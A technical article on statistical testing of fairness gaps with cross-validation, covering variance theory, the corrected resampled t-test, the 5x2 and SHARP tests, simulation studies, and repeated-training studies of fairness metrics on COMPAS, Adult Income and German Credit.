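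The 1/J term accounts for the variance added when random splits test some people more often than others, which makes the average over splits weight people slightly unequally. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) derives an exact formula for the variance of a cross-validated average. For a fixed model, the extra variance from this unequal weighting is (σ_P²/n)(1 − f)/(fJ), the same amount that the 1/J term adds. With ten splits that each test on 20% of the people, it raises the variance by 40%, and with a thousand splits by 0.4%.

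For a fixed model, a thousand rounds of training and testing closely approximate a result that can be calculated from the counts of people alone. The result is correct, but the repetition adds no evidence about the gap.

In a single run of ten separate folds, no two test sets overlap, so with a fixed model the true ρ is zero. The correction assumes 0.1, so it more than doubles a variance that was already right and lowers the lender's t from 2.16 to 1.49. If the lender repeats the 10-fold procedure 30 times, test sets from different repetitions overlap, and the corrected standard error comes within 2% of the right one.

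Some analysts average the ten values within each repetition first and then run a t-test on the 30 averages. With a fixed model and folds of equal size, all 30 averages would be identical, because each one covers the same people with the same predictions, so the spread would be zero and t would be infinite. O'Connell and Speiser show that the spread between repetitions measures only the noise from dividing the data at random. In large samples, this noise is usually negligible compared with the uncertainty from which people are in the dataset. Applying Nadeau and Bengio's factor to the 30 averages doesn't help, because it only rescales the variance between repetitions.

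### When the training data matter too

So far the model has stayed fixed. A claim about the training procedure must also allow for the fact that another dataset would have produced another model. O'Connell and Speiser track the two ways in which each person affects a cross-validated average: through their own result when tested, and through the models they help to train. To a first approximation, for k-fold cross-validation,

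Var(d̄) ≈ (σ_P² + σ_T² + 2γ) / n.

σ_T² is the variance of one person's influence, as a training example, on the model's expected performance. γ is the covariance between that influence and the person's own test result. The ordinary standard error, which is based on the number of people, accounts only for σ_P²/n. Because γ can be negative, the omitted part can be positive or negative, so the ordinary standard error may be too small or too large.

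In a simulation by O'Connell and Speiser, the omitted training terms made up 45% of the variance, so leaving them out would have understated the standard error by a factor of about 1.35. The model predicted each outcome from a weighted average of nearby training examples and was scored by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes.

The corrected t-test does little about this. O'Connell and Speiser's formulas imply that, with many random splits, the corrected variance includes the training variance, σ_T², multiplied by [f/(1 − f)]². If each split trains on 90% of the people, that is 1/81 of the training variance. The corrected variance also includes the covariance term with the wrong sign. The correction is exact only when γ and σ_T² balance in a particular way or are both zero. If half the people are used for training and half for testing, the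 corrected variance includes all of σ_T², but this is the training variance of models trained on only half the people.

This favors a single run of ten folds, whose extra conservatism covers a training variance up to about 1.1 times σ_P² if γ is zero. Repeating 10-fold cross-validation many times removes that margin, so repeating it and applying the correction gives a more precise test of the fixed model but a less safe test of the procedure.

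O'Connell and Speiser also dispute the common belief that using more folds raises the variance because the training sets overlap more. To a first approximation, the variance does not depend on k, provided the training procedure behaves the same at the slightly different training sizes. Each person has the same weight as a test case and the same total weight as a training example, whatever the number of folds. So using five folds instead of ten does not remove the dependence.

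### Why group gaps are a special case

Most of this theory was developed for comparing two models on the same people, whereas a fairness test compares two groups of people under the same model. Nobody belongs to both groups, so the sample from group A is independent of the sample from group B. The two rates in a fold are connected only through the model.

In fold i, the observed gap is Δ(fᵢ), the gap that the fold's model would show over the whole population, plus the sampling errors of the two groups' rates. If the model is stable, Δ(fᵢ) is nearly the same in every fold, so the observed gaps vary mainly because of sampling error. These errors are independent because the folds contain different people, so the naive t-test is close to valid.

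The t-test across folds also comes close to the two-proportion test. If group A has n_A actual positives and a true positive rate of p_A, its rate in one of k equal folds has variance p_A(1 − p_A)/(n_A/k). The t-test divides the sample variance by k, so the number of folds cancels out, leaving p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A on average. Adding the same expression for group B gives the squared standard error of the unpooled two-proportion test.

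For the lender, the standard error that both methods estimate is 0.049. The paired test on the ten folds gave 0.037 because ten values are too few to estimate a spread precisely. In samples of ten from a normal distribution, the sample standard deviation lies between 0.55 and 1.45 times the true one 95% of the time. The t distribution compensates with a higher threshold for significance, which reduces power somewhat. The two-proportion test doesn't have this problem because the variance of a proportion follows from the proportion itself.

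Overlapping test sets break this agreement, as the table of repeated splits shows. An unstable model also breaks it if the claim is about the training procedure. The procedure described earlier produces models that lean against one group or the other depending on the training data. Any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their people, so all ten models may well lean the same way. With enough test cases, the t-test will then show a significant gap. The ten models do have that gap, but it would be wrong to attribute it to the procedure, whose average gap is zero. Running more folds on the same data would only strengthen the apparent evidence for the wrong conclusion. The evaluator would need fresh datasets to discover that the direction was arbitrary.

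Because the same model is applied to both groups, some of the instability in their rates cancels out when the gap is computed. A model that is slightly more lenient toward everyone raises both true positive rates and may leave the gap unchanged. A model that relies more on a predictor that works well for only one group can change the gap a lot while overall accuracy hardly changes. The gap itself therefore has to be stable, and an evaluator cannot infer this from steady accuracy. A paired t-test uses the gap in each fold, whereas Welch's test ignores any link between the two groups' rates. Neither test can detect a shift in the gap that all the folds share.

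### Stability and the central limit theorems

Statisticians have proved central limit theorems that establish how stable a model must be for such tests to be valid in large samples. Under these theorems, a suitably scaled average approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows. The theorems differ mainly in what the average estimates.

Bayle and colleagues centre their theorem on the average error of the k fitted models. Their condition concerns loss stability, which is based on the difference between a trained model's loss on a new test person and its average loss over the population. Loss stability is the mean squared change in this difference when the model is retrained with one training example replaced by a fresh one. It must be o(σ²/n), meaning that it shrinks faster than σ²/n as the dataset grows, where σ² is again a per-person variance.

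Many methods satisfy this condition. Bayle and colleagues point to stochastic gradient descent (the step-by-step method used to fit neural networks) and a broad class of penalised models, where loss stability shrinks at the rate 1/n². They also mention nearest-neighbour methods, decision trees and ensembles. With a fixed number of folds, such as ten, it is enough to meet an even weaker condition that, apart from a constant, the trained model's loss converges to a fixed function of the test person. For methods with a random element, such as random forests, the theorem treats the random seed as given, so it doesn't cover how much the results would change with another seed.

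Under these conditions, an interval based on the ordinary variance of the out-of-fold losses has the right coverage in large samples. This result supports treating people, rather than folds, as the observations. Bayle and colleagues point out that the popular t-tests on splits lack such a guarantee. Some intervals have guaranteed coverage at every sample size, but in an experiment with ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients), the narrowest of these was 91 times as wide as the widest interval from the central limit theorem.

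The theorem applies to averages of losses over people, but a gap in true positive rates is a difference between two ratios, because the number of actual positives in each group is random. The standard large-sample argument for ratios should extend the theorem to this gap, provided each group has plenty of positives.

*Asymptotics of Cross-Validation* (Austern and Zhou, 2020) also proves a theorem for the average performance of the training procedure, under stronger conditions. In Bayle and colleagues' summary, the loss itself must be stable at a rate faster than 1/n, without first subtracting the model's average loss. The effect of replacing one training example must also depend very little on whether another has been replaced, and the algorithm must treat all training examples alike. The variance in this theorem includes the training terms σ_T² and 2γ.

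Subtracting the average makes such a difference because a new training set can make a model slightly worse for everybody. If the target is the average error of the k fitted models, it rises by the same amount as the estimate, so the change causes no estimation error. The average performance of the procedure is fixed, however, so the same change becomes an error when estimating it.

Lei's survey *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) covers central limit theorems for both targets. According to O'Connell and Speiser, they coincide to a first approximation when σ_T² is zero. This happens in the limit when the evaluator scores a model with the same smooth loss that it was trained to minimise. A smooth loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small change in the fitted model hardly changes its expected loss. Two examples are logistic regression fitted by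 maximum likelihood and scored by log-loss, and least-squares regression scored by squared error. The second example fits Bates and colleagues' finding that the estimands converge for least-squares regression as the sample grows.

Fairness metrics do not generally have this property. An ordinary classifier is not trained to optimise one group's true positive rate or the gap between two groups' rates, and a small shift in the decision boundary changes these rates directly. An evaluator making a claim about a training procedure therefore has no general reason to ignore σ_T².

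σ_T² is also hard to estimate. Austern and Zhou's variance estimator repeatedly runs leave-one-out cross-validation on datasets half the original size, and each run trains one model per person in the dataset. Bates and colleagues judge this computationally infeasible for most learning algorithms.

In small datasets, even the conditions for the simpler theorem may fail. Bates and colleagues simulated a logistic regression with 90 observations and 1,000 features, and found that intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They say it is unclear how the large-sample theory relates to cases like this one. The interval that requires the weakest assumptions is for the k fitted models. Cross-validation tracks the procedure's average performance better than the final model's, but an interval for that average requires the strongest assumptions.

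### Averaging fold rates or pooling the counts

Selection rates, true positive rates and similar metrics are fractions, and the denominator can change from fold to fold. An evaluator can compute the rate in every fold and average the rates, or add up the counts from all the folds and compute one rate. If fold i has nᵢ actual positives and a true positive rate of rᵢ, then

pooled rate = average of the fold rates + Cov(nᵢ, rᵢ) / n̄,

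where n̄ is the average number of positives per fold and the covariance is taken over the folds. The two rates agree if every fold has the same number of positives. Otherwise they can be far apart. Suppose that one fold has a single good borrower, whom the model rejects, and another has nine, of whom it approves eight. The average of the two rates is 0.44, but the model approved eight of the ten good borrowers, a pooled rate of 0.80.

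With a stable model and random folds, averaging the fold rates and pooling the folds are both unbiased, but averaging is noisier for a small group. If the lender's data included a third group with 20 good borrowers, divided at random over ten folds, a fold with one of these borrowers would count as much as a fold with five, and the variance of the average would be about 30% larger than that of the pooled rate.

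Some folds would also have no good borrowers from this group, so the group's true positive rate in those folds would be zero divided by zero. The chance is about 12% for any given fold, and roughly four runs in five would contain at least one such fold. If the software fills in a zero, a true rate of 0.72 would come out at about 0.63 on average, which creates a gap even when the groups' true rates are equal. Leaving these folds out avoids this bias, but the t-test for the small group then rests on fewer values than the test for the large group, and a paired test has to discard the large group's results for those folds as well.

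Pooling avoids all these problems if the group has at least one positive in the data. Forman and Scholz (2010) studied the same choice for the F-measure, which combines positive predictive value and true positive rate, and recommended computing it from the total counts.

Stratifying the folds, so that each has the same share of every combination of group and outcome, brings the averaged and pooled true and false positive rates closer together. It doesn't equalise the denominators of positive predictive values, because these depend on how many people the model approves in each fold. For ratios of errors, such as the ratio of false negatives to false positives in treatment equality, averaging also introduces a bias. If one fold has 4 false negatives and 8 false positives, and another has 8 and 4, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their average is 1.25, but the pooled ratio is 1, because the model made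 12 errors of each kind.

Pooling has a drawback for the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Pooled AUC compares scores from different models, whose scales may differ. Calculating AUC fold by fold compares only people in the same fold, which with ten folds uses a tenth of the possible pairs. O'Connell and Speiser show that the noise from using fewer pairs grows with the number of folds and is worse for rare outcomes. They recommend holding out every combination of a fold of positives and a fold of negatives, which tests each pair exactly once but requires k² models instead of k.

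With pooled counts, the standard error for the training procedure still depends on ρ. Barrainkua and colleagues add up each group's confusion matrices over the folds and divide the total by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, with a separate ρ for each group and algorithm. They object to a single value because it would imply that all algorithms are equally complex and generalise equally well. With ten folds and ρ = 0.1 for both groups, the lender's 400 and 100 good borrowers would count as about 211 and 53. The standard error of the gap would rise from 0.049 to 0.068, and z would fall to about 1.2. For a stable model tested on separate folds, ρ is close to zero, so the counts need no reduction.

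## Simulations: how often tests on folds report a difference that is not there

A t-test on fold-level values can be overconfident, but how overconfident depends on a correlation that researchers cannot determine from a single dataset. They have therefore tried the tests on simulated problems where they know there is no difference. Like most of the theory, almost all of this work compares two models on the same people rather than two groups under one model, so only some of the results apply to fairness gaps.

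### Building a true null

To measure a test's false positive rate, researchers set up two learning methods that are equally accurate on average. They draw a dataset, cross-validate both methods, apply the test to the fold-by-fold differences in accuracy, and note whether p is below 0.05. They repeat this with many fresh datasets, and the share of significant results is the false positive rate, which should be about 5%.

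The training procedures being compared are equal only on average. On any one dataset, one of them produces a slightly better model by chance. A test that detects this has found a real difference between the fitted models, but the simulation counts it as a false positive because the null hypothesis is about the procedures. An auditor of one deployed model would not call that an error, so the published false positive rates apply mainly to claims about procedures.

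Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, simulated cases with no true difference in two ways. In the first, he trained no models. He invented two algorithms with the same overall error rate, each of which erred more often on a different half of the population. A random sample rarely contains equal numbers from both halves, so one algorithm nearly always looked slightly better. The t-test on repeated random splits magnified this chance difference, and its false positive rate rose as he added splits. The t-test on separate folds did not have this problem. Because the simulation involved no training, the overlap between test sets must have caused the excess false positives.

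For the second null, Dietterich compared a decision-tree learner with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each case the class of the most similar training case. He made one of them worse until their average accuracies matched. With real training, the t-test on ten folds found a difference that was not there up to twice as often as it should have. He concluded that nobody should use the t-test on repeated random splits, and advised caution with the t-test on ten folds.

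### The 5×2 test

Dietterich's alternative, the 5×2 test, uses five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation. In each repetition, the evaluator divides the data into halves, trains both methods on one half and tests them on the other, then swaps the halves. This gives two differences in error rate, d₁ and d₂, and a variance estimate s² = (d₁ − d₂)²/2. The test statistic is

t = (d₁ from the first repetition) / √[(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)/5],

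with 5 degrees of freedom. With two folds, the training sets do not overlap. The numerator is a single difference because Dietterich had found that the average over folds was occasionally far off, which produced the very large t values.

Using only one of the ten differences wastes data, and the choice of which one is arbitrary. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, noticed that the result could change with factors that should not affect it. His version puts all ten differences in the numerator. In his simulations, it had fewer false positives and more power, meaning it detected real differences more often.

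For the lender, each half would contain 200 of group A's good borrowers and 50 of group B's. The gap in one half then has a standard error of about 0.07, even if the model is perfectly stable. With 5 degrees of freedom, t must exceed 2.57, so the gap in that half would have to be about 0.18. If the true gap is 0.08, the 5×2 test would detect it roughly 15% of the time, compared with about 40% for the two-proportion test.

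### How common the mistake is

The warning has had little effect, at least in biomedical research. Zeng and colleagues searched journals with an impact factor of at least 15 for papers from June 2020 to June 2025 that used cross-validation to compare predictive models. Of the 1,875 papers they found, 1,008 gave no clear significance test or confidence interval for the comparison. Many others described their procedure too vaguely or did not base it on folds. That left 210 papers with a fold-based test clear enough to judge. Of these, 204 (97%) treated the folds as independent, and four of the other six used the corrected resampled t-test.

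The share was no lower in journals with stricter statistical policies or in papers that shared their data and code. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers and reviewers do not know about the problem, and admit that they made the same mistake in earlier work. A large difference may remain significant in a valid test, so they do not conclude that 97% of the findings are wrong.

### The tests in 420 scenarios

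Zeng and colleagues used four large datasets: handwritten digits, brain scans, forest cover and networks of metabolic reactions. They drew a sample of 100 to 2,000 cases and made two copies of it. In each copy, they independently shuffled the labels of the same share of cases, between 10% and 100%. They trained the same algorithm on both copies with the same folds, and tested both models against the original labels. The copies were equally noisy, so neither model had an advantage on average. They repeated this with up to 100 separate samples for each of 420 combinations of dataset, sample size, noise level and tuning method.

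With one 10-fold run, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test reported a difference that was not there about 19% of the time. Their false positive rate was clearly above 5% in about 64% of scenarios. This criterion is lenient, because in a scenario with 100 samples a test needed at least ten false positives before the confidence interval for its rate excluded 5%.

With 30 repetitions of the 10-fold procedure, the false positive rate was 77%, and the tests failed in every scenario. The rate approaches 100% with more repetitions, because the t statistic keeps growing with the number of rounds.

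These two figures fit the variance formulas for correlated folds. If every pair of fold-level values had a correlation of 0.13, a t-test at the 5% level would report a difference that is not there 19% of the time with ten values and 77% of the time with 300. By the same formulas, the corrected resampled t-test, which assumes a correlation of 0.1, would do so about 9% of the time with 300 values, which is still above the intended 5%.

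Zeng and colleagues also included the empirical test of differences, which a few brain-imaging studies have used. Its p-value is twice the share of fold-level differences that have the less common sign. If 285 of 300 differences favour one model and 15 favour the other, p = 2 × 15/300 = 0.10. Extra rounds of cross-validation leave this share, and so the p-value, roughly the same. But a significance test should measure how precisely the data determine the average difference, and this one measures how much the difference varies from fold to fold. For the lender's gap of 0.08, with a stable model and random splits that test on 20% of the applicants, about a fifth of the fold-level gaps would have the opposite sign, so the p-value would be about 0.4.

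To measure power, the researchers shuffled labels in only one of the two copies, so the model trained on the other copy really was better. The table includes their own test, SHARP.

| Test | False positives | Power | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test, one 10-fold run | 19% on average | Not meaningful | Well below 95% |
| Paired t-test, 30 repetitions | 77% on average | Not meaningful | Well below 95% |
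| Corrected resampled t-test | Clearly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with five folds and 44% with ten | Second to SHARP | 95% on average with five folds, but uneven |
| 5×2 t-test | Controlled | 27.8 points below SHARP | Close to 100% |
| Empirical test of differences | Controlled | Lowest of the valid tests | Close to 100% |
| SHARP | Controlled | Highest | 96% |

The ranking of the top two methods is not settled. Under a second way of simulating the data, the corrected resampled t-test controlled false positives, had about the same power as SHARP with five folds, and gave intervals with stable coverage.

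On the metabolic data, entering every case into the t-test separately, instead of averaging within folds, raised the false positive rate from 24% to 38% for one 10-fold run. This seems to contradict the central limit theorems, which support treating individuals as the observations. However, different labels were shuffled at random in each copy, so the fitted models really do differ, and a test on individual cases is good at detecting that. The simulation counts such a detection as an error, but it is one only for someone making a claim about the training procedure.

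### How SHARP works

SHARP (Split-HAlf RePeated) creates pairs of results that share no data, so it can estimate both the variance of the fold-level values and their correlation. Ordinary cross-validation cannot separate the two.

1. Divide the dataset at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Run k-fold cross-validation separately within each half and average the fold-level differences. This gives one value per half, D_A and D_B.
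3. Repeat the process J times with new halves. Zeng and colleagues used 60 repetitions with five folds, or 30 with ten.
4. Estimate the variance σ² of a single half's value, and the correlation ρ between values from different repetitions.
5. Divide the average of all 2J values by its standard error to get a z statistic.

Step 4 works as follows. Two halves from the same repetition are independent, so (D_A − D_B)²/2 equals σ² on average. Halves from different repetitions share some people, so half of their squared difference equals σ²(1 − ρ) on average. Comparing the two averages gives ρ. The average of all the values then has variance

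σ²[1/(2J) + (J − 1)ρ/J].

Zeng and colleagues tried several ways to estimate σ² and ρ. They chose a score test, which estimates both assuming the null hypothesis is true, because it controlled false positives best.

If a model does not change between splits, ρ is exactly one half, and with many repetitions the formula gives the ordinary standard error based on the number of people, as the corrected resampled t-test does. SHARP is useful when the training data affect the result, because the models in half A and half B learned from different people, so the difference between the halves includes the effect of training. The corrected resampled t-test mostly relies on an assumption about that effect.

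The drawback is that every model trains on less than half the data. If the methods improve at different rates with more data, the one that is better on half the data may not be better on all of it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the corrected resampled t-test as a reasonable alternative, especially for small samples.

### The cost of halving

A benchmark of confidence intervals for a single model's error suggests that this drawback can be large. In *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) compared 13 methods on 19 sources of data with up to seven learning algorithms. They generally drew 500 datasets of 100 to 10,000 cases for each problem, and they used 100,000 further cases to find the true error.

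They dropped the 5×2 method, whose intervals should have contained the true error 95% of the time. For random forests, the intervals contained it about 90% of the time on small datasets and much less often on large ones. The method trains on half the data, and forests keep improving with more data, so its intervals increasingly centred on the wrong value.

Zeng and colleagues had found the opposite, that the 5×2 test's intervals were too wide. This is probably partly because they defined the true difference as the average of the cross-validated differences over all their samples. That definition could hide a bias from training on fewer cases, and the same doubt applies to SHARP's 96% coverage. Comparing two models also cancels some of the bias, since both lose accuracy when they train on less data.

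For datasets of more than about 100 cases, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend the corrected resampled t method with 90% of the data for training and at least 25 repetitions. Their other recommendation is Conservative-Z, an older method by Nadeau and Bengio that also splits the data into halves, but only to estimate the standard error. The estimate itself comes from splits of the full dataset. The standard error is too large because it describes a dataset half the size. With a stable model, the lender would get a standard error of about 0.07 instead of 0.049.

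The benchmark covers only losses that average over all cases, not true positive rates or the gaps between them. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues note that both recommended methods could in theory handle other metrics. They also found that every method failed in some settings. They excluded three datasets with extreme outliers or highly correlated features from their main results because all the methods did badly on them.

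### Choosing folds and repetitions to reach significance

An analyst can choose the number of folds and repetitions freely, and few readers will question the choice. Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues, in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models* (2025), measured how much this choice affects the result. In each fold, they trained a logistic regression and made two versions of it, one by adding a random vector to its coefficients and the other by subtracting the same vector. The design gives neither version an advantage, but for a given vector one may really be more accurate, so the share of significant results is not strictly a false positive rate. Still, that share should not depend on how many times the analyst repeats the cross-validation.

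The share of significant results depended heavily on the cross-validation setup. In one of the three datasets, from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, the task was to predict a child's sex from brain scans. Going from one repetition to ten raised the share of significant results by 0.49 on average, while going from two folds to 50 raised it by 0.07. The researchers saw similar patterns with data on autism and Alzheimer's disease, and with a small neural network in place of logistic regression.

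The corrected t-test gave larger p-values, but they still varied with the number of folds and repetitions. Some of this variation is harmless. A single two-fold run leaves a t-test with one degree of freedom, so t must exceed 12.7 to be significant, and almost any other set-up will detect more differences. Greater sensitivity with more folds is therefore not proof of false positives, but it still lets an analyst choose the number of folds that gives the result they want.

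Jafrasteh and colleagues also compared five ordinary classifiers, applying four significance tests to each of 25 combinations of fold and repetition numbers, for 100 combinations in total. On the ABCD data, no pair of classifiers differed significantly in all 100, but almost every pair did in at least one. On the Alzheimer's data, the best and worst classifiers were only two percentage points apart, yet some combinations still produced significant differences.

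In a fairness audit, a critic can repeat the cross-validation until a small gap becomes significant, and a vendor who wants a clean result can run two folds once and report no significant gap. Deciding on the set-up before seeing any results prevents both. Zeng and colleagues ask authors to report the number of folds and repetitions, the exact test, whether it is one- or two-sided, and how many values went into it.

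### What carries over to gaps between groups

Nobody seems to have published a simulation of fold-based tests for a gap between two groups under one model. Among the closest related work, *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) simulates significance tests for ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, which plot true positive rates against false positive rates. According to the paper, ABROCA is hard to test because its distribution is skewed, especially when groups or outcomes are unbalanced.

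The effect of repeating cross-validation can be calculated without a simulation if the model does not change between splits. The false positive rates below assume that both groups have the same true rate and that an evaluator runs the naive t-test on the fold-level gaps. They follow from the variance formulas for a fixed model and are not published results.

| Source of the fold-level gaps | Number of gaps | False positive rate of the test |
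|---|---|---|
| One 10-fold run | 10 | 5% |
| Random splits, 20% for testing | 10 | 26% |
| Random splits, 20% for testing | 100 | 70% |
| Random splits, 20% for testing | 1,000 | 90% |
| 10-fold run repeated 30 times | 300 | 73% |

The last figure is close to the 77% that Zeng and colleagues found for model comparisons. Most of the extra false positives from repeating cross-validation therefore come from testing the same people again, which affects comparisons between groups as much as comparisons between models. It also affects an auditor who cares only about one fixed model.

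Joshi's tests are one-tailed, so their false positive rate approaches 50% rather than 100% as the number of repetitions grows. The size of his t statistics suggests that his values came from 250 random splits, each testing on 30% of the people. If so, a test at the 5% level would report bias against Black people about 44% of the time when there was none.

The 19% error rate for a single 10-fold run applies less directly to fairness tests. It comes from overlapping training data, so it depends on how unstable the models are, and Zeng and colleagues made them unstable by shuffling the labels. Comparing models on the same people also removes much of the sampling error, because both models get the same easy cases right. Most of the remaining error comes from chance variation in training. In a fairness test, the two groups consist of different people, so their sampling errors add up and chance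 variation in training is probably a smaller part of the total.

For a claim about the k fitted models, a test on a single run should therefore have a false positive rate close to 5% in large samples. For a claim about the training procedure, the rate could be anywhere from about 5% to well above that. In the simulation by O'Connell and Speiser in which training terms made up 45% of the variance, a ten-fold t-test that left out those terms would report a difference that is not there about 13% of the time.

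The problem may be worst for small groups. Dietterich gives the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier on a dataset with a small cluster of one class. If two-fold cross-validation puts the whole cluster in one half, both models do badly, because one is trained without any such cases and the other misclassifies ordinary cases as members of the cluster. If the cluster is split evenly between the halves, both models do well. A small group whose records differ from everyone else's could have the same effect on a fairness gap. Barrainkua and colleagues cross-validated several fairness-enhancing methods on a German credit dataset, using 100 different divisions into ten folds, and found that the gap in true positive rates between age groups varied more than accuracy did.

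Fairness evaluators often report the absolute size of a gap, which cannot be negative, and this creates a problem that model comparisons usually avoid. If the lender's two groups had equal true positive rates, the absolute gaps in ten folds would still average about 0.12 because of sampling error. A t-test of whether that average is zero would give t ≈ 4.2 and p ≈ 0.002. The test needs signed gaps, so that chance differences can cancel out.

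*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) corrects a similar bias in measures of how much a model's performance varies across groups. On a real dataset, the uncorrected estimates showed statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected ones did not.

SHARP could be applied to signed gaps almost unchanged, because its two halves are independent whatever the evaluator measures in them. But halving the data also halves the smallest group. Group B's 100 good borrowers would become 50 per half, or five per fold with ten folds. A group with 20 good borrowers would have only two per fold, even with five folds. Zeng and colleagues had the same problem with handwritten digits, and left out the smallest samples because SHARP could not guarantee an example of each digit in every test set.

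Halving the data can change the measured gap as well as its precision. With five folds, each SHARP model would learn from about 100 members of group B, compared with 225 in an ordinary 10-fold run on the full data. If the algorithm needs more than 100 to predict well for that group, an evaluator using SHARP may find a significant gap that the lender's final model does not have. The evaluator can avoid this by measuring the gap with the full dataset and using the halves only for the standard error, as in Conservative-Z. The interval will be wider, but centred on a gap much closer to the final model's.

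## Repeated-training studies: how far fairness gaps move

A significance test for a training procedure has to account for how much the fairness gap would vary if the procedure were run again. The amount of variation depends on the algorithm and the data, and theory does not provide it. Several research groups have measured it by training the same kind of model many times and recording the gap each time.

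A measured fairness gap can change because of different people in the test set, different people in the training set, or a different random seed. A new random split changes both sets, and often the seed as well, so the most informative experiments hold some of these fixed.

### Gaps that change with the split

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) built an open benchmark of algorithms meant to make classifiers fairer and tested them on different training-test splits. The results were sensitive to the split, and the researchers concluded that these algorithms might be more brittle than people had thought.

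Schelter, He and colleagues (2019), in *FairPrep*, blamed much of this on how the benchmark trained its models. It tuned the settings of the fairness methods but left the underlying models at the software's defaults. It also chose some settings by their performance on the test set and did not fix the seeds for its splits, so Schelter and colleagues could not reproduce the results directly. They ran 1,344 experiments with 16 seeds on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 borrowers. With default settings, the results varied by a similar amount. Tuning the models often made them more accurate and their fairness metrics more stable.

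So part of the movement came from badly fitted models. But tuning cannot remove the variation caused by randomly choosing which borrowers go in the test set. Each test set had 200 borrowers, about 140 of them good. If a third of the good borrowers were women, and the model approved 85% of good borrowers of either sex, sampling error alone would give the gap in true positive rates a standard deviation of about 0.06. A tuned model may also look steadier because it approves nearly everyone, which leaves little room for a gap in either direction.

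Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2019), in *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems*, used five-fold cross-validation with 30 seeds. Giving every fold the same share of good and bad outcomes made little difference to their fairness metrics. On German Credit, they compared borrowers under 25 with older ones, but only 105 borrowers were in the younger group, or about 21 per fold. One of their metrics, which measures how much the predictions reveal about a person's group, produced extreme outliers, mainly on this small dataset.

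### Many models tested on the same people

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, split the data into a training set and a test set. They then usually trained 101 models, each on its own bootstrap sample of the training set (a sample of the same size, drawn with replacement), and tested them all on the same people. Within one split, the gap can therefore change only because of training. They repeated the whole process on other splits, usually ten in all.

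Their main measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two models from the same procedure, trained on different samples, make the same prediction for a given person. If B₀ of B models predict the negative class and B₁ the positive class, the estimate is

SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)].

Self-consistency is 1 when all the models agree on a prediction and about 0.5 when they split evenly. With 101 models, an 82 to 19 split gives 0.69. The value doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct, so models that all make the same wrong prediction also get a 1.

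On COMPAS, the Broward County data that Chouldechova studied, random forests had a self-consistency below 0.7 for about half of the people. It was close to 0.5 for nearly a quarter, so their forecasts depended almost entirely on which training sample the researchers drew. Self-consistency was practically the same for white and non-white people. On Adult Income, a census dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000, predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

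Unstable predictions for individuals do not necessarily make a group's rate unstable. If the models' disagreements are independent from person to person, the rate in a group of n people has a standard deviation across models of

√[(1 − average SC) / (2n)].

With an average self-consistency of 0.77, that comes to 0.034 for the lender's 100 good borrowers in group B, but 0.003 if there were 10,000. In a large group, the only movement left comes from changes that many members share, such as when a retrained model becomes stricter with the whole group.

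For COMPAS, Cooper and colleagues extended the experiment to 100 splits with 1,001 logistic regressions each. The average error rate was 33.3% for non-white people, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point, and 33.2% for white people, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Individual models could have much larger gaps. In a smaller run with 1,010 random forests, two forests had an overall error rate of about 37.5%, but one misclassified 40.5% of non-white people and 31.5% of white people, while the other misclassified 35.2% and 42.2%, respectively. The researchers concluded that the average of many unfair models is "essentially fair", and that experiments with only a few models are unreliable.

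Besides retraining, the choice of split probably contributed to these swings. The three forests with the largest error gaps against white people all came from one of the ten splits, and the three with the largest gaps in false positives against non-white people all came from a different split. If the split made no difference, each of these coincidences would have about a 1% chance of occurring.

The near-equality also holds only for overall error. The paper's tables give false positives and false negatives as shares of the whole group, so the two figures add up to the error rate. The usual false positive rate instead divides false positives by the number of people who are actually negative. The rates below are calculated from the averages Cooper and colleagues report for ten splits, and do not appear in their paper. On COMPAS, a positive prediction is a prediction that the person will reoffend.

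| Data and model | Group | Overall error | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | Non-white | 33.0% | 29% | 63% |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | White | 33.2% | 21% | 47% |
| COMPAS, random forest | Non-white | 36.9% | 35% | 61% |
| COMPAS, random forest | White | 35.9% | 26% | 49% |
| Adult Income, random forest | Women | 9.0% | 4% | 54% |
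| Adult Income, random forest | Men | 21.2% | 14% | 63% |

Averaged over many unstable models, non-white people who did not reoffend were still more likely to receive a wrong forecast than white people who did not reoffend. Equalized odds fails on COMPAS by a wide margin, even though the errors balance overall. Chouldechova's formula would lead one to expect this, because the two groups' base rates differ, at about 49% and 39% in these figures.

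On Adult Income, the direction of the gap in false negatives depends on the denominator. Cooper and colleagues treat this dataset as one of two exceptions in which a disparity remained, and report more false negatives among men (11.6% of all men, against 5.3% of all women). But a larger share of the men in the data have high incomes. Among high earners, the models misclassified 46% of the women and 37% of the men.

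German Credit needed far more computation, with 1,001 models trained on each of 1,000 splits. The error rate was 28.8% for women and 27.9% for men, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 2.3 points. Cooper and colleagues interpret this as statistical equality, though they also say the dataset is too small to generalise from reliably. All the models used data from the same 1,000 borrowers. Even if 300 of those were women, the standard error of the gap would be at least two percentage points, so the data would be compatible with a true error rate four points higher for women.

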